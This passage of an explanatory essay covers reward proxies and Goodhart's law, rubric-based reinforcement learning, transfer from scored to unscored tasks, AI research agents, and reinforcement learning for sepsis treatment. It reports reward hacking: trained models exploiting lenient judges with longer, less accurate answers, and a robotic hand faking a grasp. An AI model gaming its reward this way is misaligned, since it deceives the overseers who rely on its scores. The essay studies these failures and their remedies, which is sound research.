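To see why, suppose the proxy and the true reward both give 0 to the worst farming plan and 10 to the best. A third plan, P, has a true reward of 6, but the proxy gives it 8. The system could also gamble, following the best plan with a probability of 70% and the worst plan otherwise. This gamble scores 7 on both rewards, so it ranks above P on the true reward but below P on the proxy. Whenever a plan's two scores differ, some gamble has a value between them, and the two rewards rank that gamble and the plan in opposite orders. An unhackable proxy must therefore give every plan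 its true score. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies that can't randomise between whole plans.

The result changes if the system chooses from a fixed, finite list of policies. A useful, unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward then always exists. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally. Rewarding it for the attic and bedroom is safe, because a higher score never means a worse outcome. Rewarding it only for the attic isn't safe, because the robot would choose to clean the attic over both other rooms, even though two rooms are worth more than one. A designer can omit details only if their combined importance is no greater than that of any single thing the reward includes. To design such a reward for reducing hunger, someone would need to know how much everything left out matters.

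This strong theorem uses a strict definition, under which a single pair of misranked policies makes a proxy hackable even if training would never find them. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters if its reward undervalues doing so. They also stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked. They cite a study by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a deliberately imperfect reward led to hacking in five of nine settings. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more forgiving definition that counts a result as hacking only if the optimised policy earns a lower true reward than the policy it started from. By that standard, a food programme with a flawed score could still be an improvement.

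### What happens to the things a proxy omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied a more specific fault, in which the proxy leaves out something people value. Their argument has four steps:

1. A person values several things, but the proxy includes only some of them.
2. Resources are limited, so more of one thing eventually means less of another.
3. Reducing an omitted thing costs the system nothing and frees resources for what the proxy does include. If the system settles on a final state, it will therefore have driven every omitted thing to its minimum.
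4. As the system takes more and more from the omitted things, each further gain is worth less than what the person loses. If an omitted thing can get bad enough, the person ends up worse off than at the start, and there is no limit to how much worse.

Their example is a website that recommends content. It aims for advertising revenue and engagement but leaves out diversity and the well-being of the community. The real value is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Here is a farming version with the same arithmetic, where the proxy is harvest plus income:

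| | Harvest | Farm income | Soil | Groundwater | Proxy | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy is a good guide, because the region has plenty of soil and water but little food. A ministry might reasonably begin to trust it. After the halfway point, following the proxy leaves the region worse off than at the start. The loss is modest only because soil and groundwater cannot fall below zero in this example.

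The theorem applies to grounded rewards as much as to rubrics. For example, a reward based on a perfect measurement of the harvest could still leave out groundwater.

Several of its assumptions may fail in practice. A new vaccine or crop can improve many things at once, so the trade-off in the second step may not arise until much later. A law may prevent the system from changing something the proxy omits. What the proxy omits may also affect what it measures. For example, exhausted soil lowers later harvests, so a system that plans ten years ahead has an incentive to protect the soil. People can also change the proxy or stop using it.

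Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular changes to the proxy can produce steady improvement, which supports Silver and Sutton's idea of correcting a reward bit by bit. At each check, the person chooses the things that matter most at that point relative to the resources they use. The guarantee holds only if the system wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with the time between checks, and doesn't interfere with the checks. The person must also be able to observe the state of everything they value. In the farming example, the ministry would need someone to monitor the groundwater, but if it could arrange that, it could have put groundwater in the reward.

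### Rubric scores that rose while quality fell

Chen and colleagues expect rubrics to keep linking what people intend to how models behave, because written criteria show what a score is based on. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a score stays reliable when a model is trained to raise it. At the company Scale AI, they trained a language model with 7 billion weights on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric.

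A single judge provided the reward during training. Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then marked the answers using the same rubrics, but their marks never affected training. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B in others. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both subjects.

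Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the training judge had just begun to give credit. They calculated how much of this new credit, by weight, all three stronger models rejected:

| | Weaker judge, first check | Weaker judge, end of training | Stronger judge, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

By the end of training, most of the new credit from the weaker judge was undeserved. The medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although its training reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues described the same rise and fall, but Mahmoud and colleagues tracked training steps instead of d, so their results don't test the formula. Models with 14 and 32 billion weights exploited the judge in much the same way.

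The two judges made the same kinds of mistake, though the weaker one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion, counted implied points as stated, or accepted a related claim in place of the right one. In the diarrhoea rubric, for instance, a judge might give full credit for danger signs to an answer that lists the signs but never mentions urgent care.

A stronger judge doesn't solve the problem if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three models compare the original model's medical answers with those of the version trained by the stronger judge. The three models chose the trained version on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but chose the original on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained version gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91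 for conciseness.

The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something in the answer, and only 9% was for avoiding errors or other faults. The model learned to write longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were wrong. This explanation is based on correlations, since the researchers didn't train another model on rebalanced rubrics. They also ran each version only once, and all the judges were models. Some patients might prefer longer answers, but the fall in factual correctness is harder to excuse.

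Results from creative tasks are more mixed. Li and colleagues measured how often models trained with several rubric systems used known tricks to earn reward. On writing tasks, using a fixed rubric for each request raised the rate from 7.7% to 14.7%, yet writing quality improved slightly. In roleplay, the same method raised the rate from 6.1% to 8.5%, and quality fell by about a point. A system can therefore exploit a score and still improve for a while, as we would expect from the 2022 curves.

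A real judge has many biases, so it can be hard to tell which one a system has exploited. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore give a judge a known bias. They can then see when the system begins to exploit it, and test whether an AI agent can detect that moment from the training records.

### Remedies and how much they help

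The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty for moving away from the starting policy had much the same effect, because it made real quality level off sooner without raising it at any given distance from that policy. It is hard to know when to stop, because the training reward does not show when real quality starts to fall.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks as the model learns the rubric's standards. When training with the weaker judge stopped improving the answers, the gap stopped shrinking. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the three stronger models gave their highest score. But those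 models scored the answers using the same rubrics. With the stronger judge, the gap kept shrinking until training ended, even though the finished model's answers did worse when the judges had no rubric. The signal can therefore reveal a judge's mistakes but not a criterion missing from the rubric.

A stronger judge cut the loss of overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science, but it costs considerably more to run.

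Using several judges helps to the extent that their errors differ. Suppose a judge's errors vary as much as real quality does, so that an answer scoring 3 is worth 1.5 on average. If three judges with independent errors give an average score of 3, the answer's expected worth rises to 2.25. If half of the variation in their errors is common to all three, it rises only to 1.8. Models trained on similar text probably share many errors, and an incomplete rubric misleads them all. The title of an earlier paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, which Aouad and colleagues cite, states that groups of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

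Updating the score addresses the problem more directly. Gao and colleagues calculated that if developers divided reinforcement learning into k rounds and collected new human feedback before each one, real quality would be βd log k higher than after a single run, provided α and β stayed the same. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, one long run to a d of 7.4 gains nothing, while four shorter runs covering the same distance gain about 5.1. They had not tested this prediction, and they expected it to fail if the rounds became too short.

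When Li and colleagues let their AI designer update only the criteria, the roleplay score rose by just 0.2 points. It rose by 4.8 when the designer could also change how the judge applied and combined the criteria. The full method reduced the rate of known tricks from 6.1% to 5.3%. It also raised a larger model's score from 64.5 to 66.4, whereas fixed rubrics lowered it to 62.0. These results are encouraging, but other models judged the quality, and the AI designer may miss the same faults as those models.

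Two other methods change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the system isn't optimising a fixed list. It also tracks the reward under the full rubric, to check that leaving criteria out does more than slow training. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faults in a rubric before training starts.

Human spot checks are the obvious safeguard, but the main experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues and Li and colleagues don't measure how much such checks would help. The chance of sampling a dangerous error gives a rough idea. If 5% of answers contain one, checking 60 at random has a 95% chance of including at least one of those answers. If only 0.1% do, the chance is about 6%, and reaching 95% takes roughly 3,000 checks.

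The checker must also recognise the error. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. A doctor could spot a drink with too much salt, but checking advice on an untried planting date would take a field trial.

### A test that would settle the question

Nearly all of this evidence comes from checking one model's scores against another's. A more decisive experiment would be to train an AI adviser using scores from a rubric or a learned judge, save versions of it at several stages, and compare their real-world results. For example, researchers could randomly assign 500 villages to five versions of a farming adviser, from barely trained to heavily trained. Over several seasons, people not involved in the training would measure harvests, incomes, soil and groundwater.

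If those results kept improving as the training score rose, well beyond the point where developers would normally stop, the case for substitute scores would be much stronger. If the third version did best even though the score kept rising through the fifth, the 2022 curve would apply to farming too. Repeating the trial with updated rubrics would show whether updating them moves the peak or only delays the decline. The trial would test overoptimisation, but it would answer Byrnes's objection only if the adviser could also game the measurements.

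## Do skills learned on scored tasks carry over to unscored ones?

Researchers use the term transfer for when a system learns skills on problems with reliable scores, such as mathematics and programming, and then applies them to other problems, such as food policy. If transfer works well enough, a ministry wouldn't need a rubric or a learned judge for food policy, because nobody would have to train the system on it.

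In a review of 2025 that Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy wrote that language models practising on checkable puzzles "spontaneously develop strategies that look like 'reasoning'". They learn to break a problem into intermediate steps and to go back and forth until they work it out. Neither habit is specific to mathematics, so the hope is that both might also help with unscored tasks such as planning a vaccination campaign.

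Amodei, the best-known optimist, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he was 90% sure of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. Wing VC's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify* quotes him as saying that his remaining doubt is about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. According to *Scaling Hypothesis Holds Across Pre-Training and RL*, an online summary of the interview, he still expects skills learned on verifiable tasks to carry over to these, and thinks they already do.

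Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, is more sceptical. He points out that AI companies buy training environments from a supply chain of firms to teach their models skills such as navigating a web browser or building financial models in Excel. A system that learned as people do wouldn't need separate training for each program. This is good evidence that companies don't consider transfer reliable. But transfer may still occur, since companies would also buy these environments if that were the cheaper way to teach the skills.

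The courses do make it hard to learn much about transfer from the newest models. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra had "targeted training for professional environments", so good results on office work could come from that training. Better evidence would come from training copies of one model on different tasks and calculating

transfer = (score after training elsewhere − score before) / (score after training on the task itself − score before)

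A value of 100% would mean that practice on other tasks helped as much as practice on the task itself, and 0% would mean that it didn't help at all. But for an unscored task, both scores have to come from some kind of judge.

### Changing the questions and the reward separately

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison that allows this calculation. Every training run started with the same language model, which had 4 billion weights and no training as a chatbot. Each run went through 5,000 prompts 15 times with the same reinforcement learning algorithm. Only the prompts and the reward differed between runs.

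The prompts were competition math problems, questions with known answers from a mix of subjects, or open-ended requests, such as a teacher asking for help with a science project. The reward came from either a verifier or a reward model, which scored the whole response without seeing the correct answer.

| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval) | Harder open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) |
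|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Mixed subjects, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mixed subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Open-ended requests, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The first two columns of scores give the percentage of problems solved. The last two give win rates against older versions of GPT-4, with another language model as the judge.

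Some skill carried over from scored tasks to unscored ones, but much less reliably than in the other direction. Training on mathematics with a verifier produced 25.6 points of a possible 56.9-point gain on AlpacaEval, or 45%, and 71% of the possible gain on Arena-Hard. Training on open-ended requests, only 4.4% of which concerned mathematics or statistics, raised the MATH500 score by 7.6 points, compared with 8.2 from training on mathematics, a transfer of 93%.

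Training on more scored questions didn't close the gap. General-Reasoner, an earlier model of the same size, trained with a verifier on 46 times as many mixed-subject questions but reached only 30.3 on AlpacaEval. Keeping the same prompts and replacing the verifier with the reward model also had a limited effect, adding 4.4 points for the version that practised on mathematics and 12.7 for the one that practised on mixed subjects. Competition problems leave little room for answers to differ in more than the final result, and Yin and colleagues suggest that the choice of reward matters most when prompts leave more room.

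### How much of the gain was skill?

Some of the transfer may have come from the model simply learning to finish its answers. Before training, a quarter of its responses to Arena-Hard ran until they hit the length limit, compared with 3% after mathematics training.

A second experiment helps separate the two explanations. Yin and colleagues repeated four of the training runs on a Llama model that had already learned to follow instructions. Training on mathematics with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8 to 23.3, while training on open-ended requests raised it to 35.1. The gain from mathematics was therefore 17% of the gain from open-ended requests, and on Arena-Hard it was just 6%. The Llama model also improved less at mathematics, so it had less new skill to carry over. Even so, its result is probably the better guide for medicine and farming, where nobody would use a system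 that hadn't learned to answer questions.

The gap between the two kinds of training also appeared in a model with 8 billion weights. Training on mathematics with a verifier raised that model's AlpacaEval score from 14.2 to 35.6, while training on open-ended requests raised it to 63.6. When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced the original judge, every score fell but the order stayed the same. The gap on Arena-Hard was 14 points after the scores were adjusted for length and formatting.

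These comparisons may still underestimate what mathematics training can do. The model trained on open-ended requests learned from a reward model based on human preferences, and the judges probably favour much the same qualities, so its training closely resembled the test. Sound reasoning might matter more if the test were whether a treatment plan worked. Yin and colleagues studied only small models that gave single replies, and left long, multi-step tasks to future work.

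Their results also suggest that training on both kinds of task is a practical compromise. When the 4-billion-weight model was trained on mathematics first and open-ended requests second, it scored 83.2 on MATH500, the highest of any version of that model. It scored 48.8 on AlpacaEval, well above the score from training on mathematics alone. The second stage still needed a reward model, so the combination doesn't remove the need for human judgement.

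### Transfer from a random start

All of these models had been trained on an enormous amount of human text before the experiments began, so the skills that carried over may have come partly from people. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* rules out that possibility because its program generator and the learner that predicts the programs' output byte by byte both start with random weights.

The difficult part was deciding which programs to reward. A program that prints random bytes is as hard to predict as possible but teaches nothing. The researchers therefore measure how each output would change the learner's weights, and compare this with how the weights have moved since the halfway point of training so far. Leaving out a scaling factor, the reward is

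reward = |g · Δ|

where g is the change that the output calls for and Δ is the recent movement. Suppose the learner has only two weights, and recent training has moved the first by 2 and left the second alone. A program whose output would change both by 1 earns 1 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 2. Noise that would change them by 0 and 3 earns nothing, because it pushes in an unrelated direction. An output that the learner already predicts well also earns almost nothing, because g is close to zero.

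By round 512, this reward had led the generator to programs that print Fibonacci numbers and powers of three. None of the 164 million programs the researchers drew at random printed either sequence. Without further training, the learner could work out from examples how to reverse a string or add two small numbers.

On real text, images, speech and music, the learner's error roughly followed the formula

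error = E + A · C^(−α)

where C is the amount of computing, E is a floor that more computing can't lower, and A and α are constants for each kind of data. For text, α was 0.123. Halving the part of the error above the floor would therefore take about 280 times as much computing.

The learner is still very far from any useful skill with language. The version with a million weights needed 5.34 bits to encode each byte of web text, compared with 8 for blind guessing. Knowing only how often each character occurs in English would lower that to roughly 4.5. Larger versions did better, but the largest had fewer than 25 million weights. The researchers used real text and DNA to choose the training settings, though not to train the models.

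The researchers say programs can teach a model patterns common to many kinds of data, such as repetition and nesting, but facts about a particular world have to come from data about that world. They don't propose the method as a replacement for real data, and it may be more useful as a head start. A model that began with it needed 320 million units of real sound data to finish training, compared with 496 million for one that began with random weights, although most of its advantage in accuracy had disappeared by then.

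Predicting the next byte is also a scored task, since the correct byte is always known. The experiment is therefore good evidence that skills transfer between very different scored tasks, but it didn't test an unscored one.

### An open research question

Research is a harder test than answering a single request, because it takes days and nobody can specify in advance what a good result would look like. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that works with tables is given data unlike its training data.

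Agents using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, processors for experiments and $3,000 worth of model use to answer each question and write a paper. They couldn't look up the answers. The original authors, who had already spent months on the same questions, then marked the agents' papers as they would mark conference submissions. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the team, the idea came from co-authors at the UK's AI Security Institute.

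The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments themselves. The researchers stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The agents did better than expected, as nine of the 11 team members who answered a question about this had predicted that they would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

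Yet the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches, gave up on all of them within 14 hours, and then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who marked that paper, objected that a few failed attempts don't show that every method will fail.

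A language model reviewed the two agents' drafts and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. It raised many of the criticisms that the human markers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither looked for a new approach. A learned judge that could recognise good research might be a useful source of reward, but the reviewer assessed only bad papers, so this experiment can't show that it could recognise good ones.

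Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw most of the same failures. The evidence still covers only two questions. The markers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The team, which includes Narayanan and Kapoor, acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. It plans to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

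The length of the project was probably not the main obstacle, since a similar agent had earlier built and released an iPhone app without help. Building an app also takes many steps, but it is fairly easy to tell whether the finished app works. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, which included the app project, argues for testing AI on long, messy tasks because automatically graded ones can overstate or understate what it can do.

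### The same model with a score to raise

Claude Opus 4.8 did much better at research when it had a score. The Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) had it look for ways to correct ten known faults in smaller language models, including deceiving users, agreeing with their mistakes and revealing private information. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly proposed a training method, applied it for about half an hour and received a score.

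Chen and colleagues measured each fault with three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated what share of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the new method had closed. They then took the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 90%, 30% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score the cube root of 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 30%. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero overall, so the agents had to improve on every benchmark.

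For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The best methods also worked on larger models and in longer conversations that an automated auditor designed to provoke bad behaviour. This transfer is modest, because it is only from some measures of a fault to other measures of the same fault. It also depended on using a variety of benchmarks, since the improvement didn't generalise when agents tuned a method on only one.

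After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven faults for which the researchers made proposals. However, the researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not test and revise it. The agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck.

| | Kirgis and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
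|---|---|---|
| AI model | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Task | Answer an open question and write a paper | Reduce a known fault in a smaller model |
| Feedback during the work | Written reviews of drafts by AI | A number after each attempt |
| Final assessment | Judgement of people who had studied the same question | Benchmarks the agents hadn't seen, and an automated audit |
| Result | Both papers rejected | Improvement on all ten faults |

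Since the underlying model was the same, the contrast suggests that a score greatly affects what an agent can achieve. But the tasks also differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the score was responsible. A paper had to be original enough for a leading conference, while the agents correcting faults could adapt published methods. When those agents tried to fix a model's habit of agreeing with users, 98% of their proposals were variants of a single approach.

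The engineering succeeded in both studies. A plausible explanation is that even an open project contains many small tasks with their own checks, such as getting a program to run, and an agent that has learned to work through such checks can do so in any project. The agents in the shadow evaluation had no comparable check to show them that they had given up on a good idea too early. In a campaign against hunger, an agent could likewise test whether its model of the grain market ran correctly, but not whether the ministry was asking the right question.

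Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research. They cite *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which describes the risk of work that looks convincing but contains systematic errors that neither people nor AI notice. In the shadow evaluations, markers who knew the subject caught the errors. A health ministry that asks for a plan because it has none of its own would find errors much harder to catch.

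### Measuring transfer directly

To find out how much carries over, researchers could train two copies of a large model that already follows instructions, using the same amount of computing for each. The first would practise only on tasks with verifiers. The second would write research plans in medicine and farming, and experts would mark them. Both copies and the original model would then write plans for a new set of questions.

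A new panel of experts, who didn't know where each plan came from, would decide which plans deserved funding. If they approved 60% of the second copy's plans and 30% of the first's, about 42 plans from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers would also need to carry out a random selection of the plans, including some the panel rejected, to check whether approval predicted better harvests or healthier patients.

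The most informative experiment would repeat this with a steadily wider range of scored tasks. General-Reasoner's results suggest that adding more questions of the same kind helps little, but training on a mixture of mathematics, programming, simulated epidemics and crop models might produce more general skills. If transfer rose towards 100% as the range widened, a ministry could reasonably rely on a system that had never trained on food policy. If it levelled off near the Llama model's 17%, the system would still have to learn most of the skill by practising on the problem itself, with measured results or human judgement as the reward.

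## What attempts on disease have shown

Medicine is a good place to test learning from measured results because hospitals already record treatments and patient outcomes. But researchers still have to decide what counts as a better result, and they have usually chosen something narrower than good health, such as 90-day survival or the price of a gram of protein.

### Putting a number on health

Health economists have a general score, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). A year in full health counts as 1, and a year in worse health counts for less, down to 0 for a state as bad as death. If a treatment gives a patient four years weighted at 0.7 each instead of two years weighted at 0.5 each, it adds 4 × 0.7 − 2 × 0.5 = 1.8 QALYs.

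The disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, measures what illness takes away. Its weights run the other way, from 0 for full health to 1 for death:

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with the illness × disability weight

Someone who lives for ten years with an illness that has a disability weight of 0.3 and then dies five years early loses 5 + 10 × 0.3 = 8 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs).

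The quality weights come from asking people, and their answers can determine which treatment is better. Suppose a patient in chronic pain has ten years to live, and a year with that pain has a weight of w. Treatment A adds four years of life but leaves the pain, for a gain of 4w. Treatment B removes the pain but adds no time, for a gain of 10(1 − w).

| Weight of a year in pain | QALYs from A | QALYs from B | Better treatment |
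|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 4.0 | B |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 2.0 | A |

Both weights are reasonable. People who live with a condition often rate it as less severe than members of the public who imagine it, and no experiment can show whose rating to use. A system trained on the same patients would learn to prescribe B with the first weight and A with the second.

Some people reject such scores altogether, because a weight of 0.6 makes an extra year of life for someone in pain count for 40% less than one for a healthy person. Since 2010, American law has barred Medicare, the public insurer for older people, from using a measure like this as a threshold for what it covers.

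### Why medicine uses substitute endpoints

Counting deaths avoids most of this argument, but it takes many patients and a long time. A trial needs about 3,200 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to 8%. For the same chance of detecting a 5-point fall in blood pressure, it needs about 140 in each group if the standard deviation is 15 points, and the answer can come within weeks. Researchers therefore often measure a substitute endpoint, a quantity they expect to change along with the outcome patients care about. Some substitutes are reliable, such as the amount of virus in the blood during HIV treatment, which is a good guide to who will stay healthy.

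The best-known failure is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST. After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress those beats. The CAST researchers first gave the drugs to every patient, then randomly assigned those whose extra beats largely disappeared to stay on the drug or take a placebo. Echt, Liebson and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, after an average of ten months, in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (1991). Of 755 patients on a drug, 63 (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) on placebo.

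The extra beats were a sign of a damaged heart, and suppressing them did not repair the heart. The drugs could also cause fatal rhythms. This is a case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy was based on a mistaken belief about causes. A system rewarded for a steady heartbeat would have prescribed these drugs to every patient in the trial and received a high score.

### How the AI Clinician learned to treat sepsis

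In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. There were an estimated 48.9 million cases and 11.0 million deaths in 2017, nearly a fifth of all deaths that year, according to *A dosing strategy model of deep deterministic policy gradient algorithm*. Doctors give fluids through a drip and, if blood pressure stays too low, drugs called vasopressors that narrow the blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care* explains that the traditional target of an average arterial pressure above 65 now seems wrong as a rule for everyone, and that doctors still debate the balance between fluids and vasopressors. This makes survival a more attractive reward for a learning system than blood pressure.

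Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. Their program, the AI Clinician, learned from the records of 17,083 patients in Boston. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes how the developers divided each record into four-hour blocks. The learning problem had three parts:

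- The state was one of 750 groups of similar patients, which a program formed from measurements such as blood pressure and laboratory results.
- The action was one of 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels.
- The reward came only at the end, and was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

The program counted how often each dose led from one state to another, then worked backwards from the survivals and deaths:

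value of a dose = 0.99 × average value of the states that followed it

Suppose that after a high dose, 60% of the patients in some state moved to a state worth 50 and the other 40% moved to one worth −20. The high dose is then worth 0.99 × 22, or 21.8. If the split after a low dose was 70% to 30%, the low dose is worth 28.7, so the program chooses the low dose. The program repeats this calculation for every state until its choices stop changing.

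The AI Clinician learned from the consequences of doctors' decisions. Nobody marked those decisions as good or bad, so the program could in principle combine them into a better policy than any doctor followed. But it was not self-learning, because all of its experience came from people. It never chose a dose and saw what happened, and its developers excluded doses that doctors had rarely given to patients in a particular state.

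In records held back for testing, mortality was lowest among patients whose doses happened to match the program's suggestions. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* concluded from this that AI dosing far exceeds the lifetime experience of human clinicians in improving outcomes, which is a stronger claim than the evidence can support.

### What past records can and can't show

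The treatment system could not start with random choices, as AlphaGo Zero did, because random doses would kill patients. Its developers therefore relied on off-policy evaluation, which estimates the results of one policy from data on another, here the doctors' treatment decisions.

The main difficulty is that doctors choose doses for a reason. Suppose 1,000 mildly ill patients and 1,000 severely ill ones are in hospital, and the dose makes no difference to anyone:

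| | Low dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 900 patients, 90 deaths | 100 patients, 10 deaths |
| Severely ill | 200 patients, 100 deaths | 800 patients, 400 deaths |
| Everyone | 17% died | 46% died |

A program that recommends the low dose for everyone would appear to save many lives, because mortality is much lower among patients whose doctors gave that dose. The AI Clinician removes some of this error by comparing patients in the same state. It can't adjust for anything missing from the records, such as how ill a patient looked to the doctor.

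There are also few records of patients whose treatment matched the program's choices throughout. The AI Clinician covered up to 72 hours of treatment, divided into 18 four-hour blocks. If doctors chose the program's dose half the time, independently in each block, only one patient in 262,144 would match in all 18, or an expected 0.07 of the 17,083 patients. With 80% agreement, the expected number would still be only about 300. An evaluation can give those few patients very large weights or fill the gaps with a statistical model, but either method makes the estimate less reliable.

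Three of the program's developers helped write *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), which warns about these problems. It tells readers to ask whether a system has access to everything that influenced the doctors, how much of the data is relevant to its policy, and whether it will behave as intended with future patients.

The four-hour blocks also cause trouble. If a record pairs a patient's average blood pressure from noon to four with the dose from the same period, that average may already reflect the dose. A program that treats it as the patient's condition before treatment can mistake an effect of the dose for the reason it was given. *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) cites two re-analyses from 2026 that concern timing: *Off by a beat*, by Tang, Yao and colleagues, and *The hidden risks of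 temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning*, by Frost, Vaidya and Harris. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) examines the length of the blocks.

### Sepsis research since 2018

Later projects have changed the algorithms and rewards more than the method of testing. *TECM** (2025) reports that AI strategies for giving heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, reduced the death rate in surgical sepsis from 1.83% to 0.74%. The figures come from two databases of past patients, so the same doubts apply.

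*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) states that its treatment policy can't be tested on live patients. One of its measures is how often the policy agrees with the doctors. Agreement offers some reassurance about safety, but a policy that always agreed would only recommend what doctors already do.

*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) looks for a better reward in clinicians' notes. The usual evaluation estimates how well a policy does under one fixed reward, but each policy in the study has a different one. The study therefore examines whether patients did worse when their treatment differed more from a policy's advice. It describes the results as associations, not causal effects.

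A policy may also fail in another part of the same hospital. The review *Beyond Prediction* (2025) describes an assessment of whether the AI Clinician could work in emergency departments. Fewer than 1% of patients had complete data by the sixth hour, and 49% had received no treatment.

In November 2026, *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* brought language models into this work, but it also selects its policies offline, without new patients. Eight years of research have therefore not settled whether the AI Clinician's approach saves lives, though a randomised trial could.

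Diabetes researchers have gone further, because blood sugar responds within hours. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023) describes a trial in which a system recommended insulin doses for 16 hospital patients. Their average blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre, but the trial had no comparison group, and blood sugar is a stand-in for outcomes such as survival. In ACCORD, a large trial that stopped its intensive blood-sugar treatment early, in 2008, 257 patients died under that treatment, compared with 203 under standard treatment.

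### The search for a simulated cell

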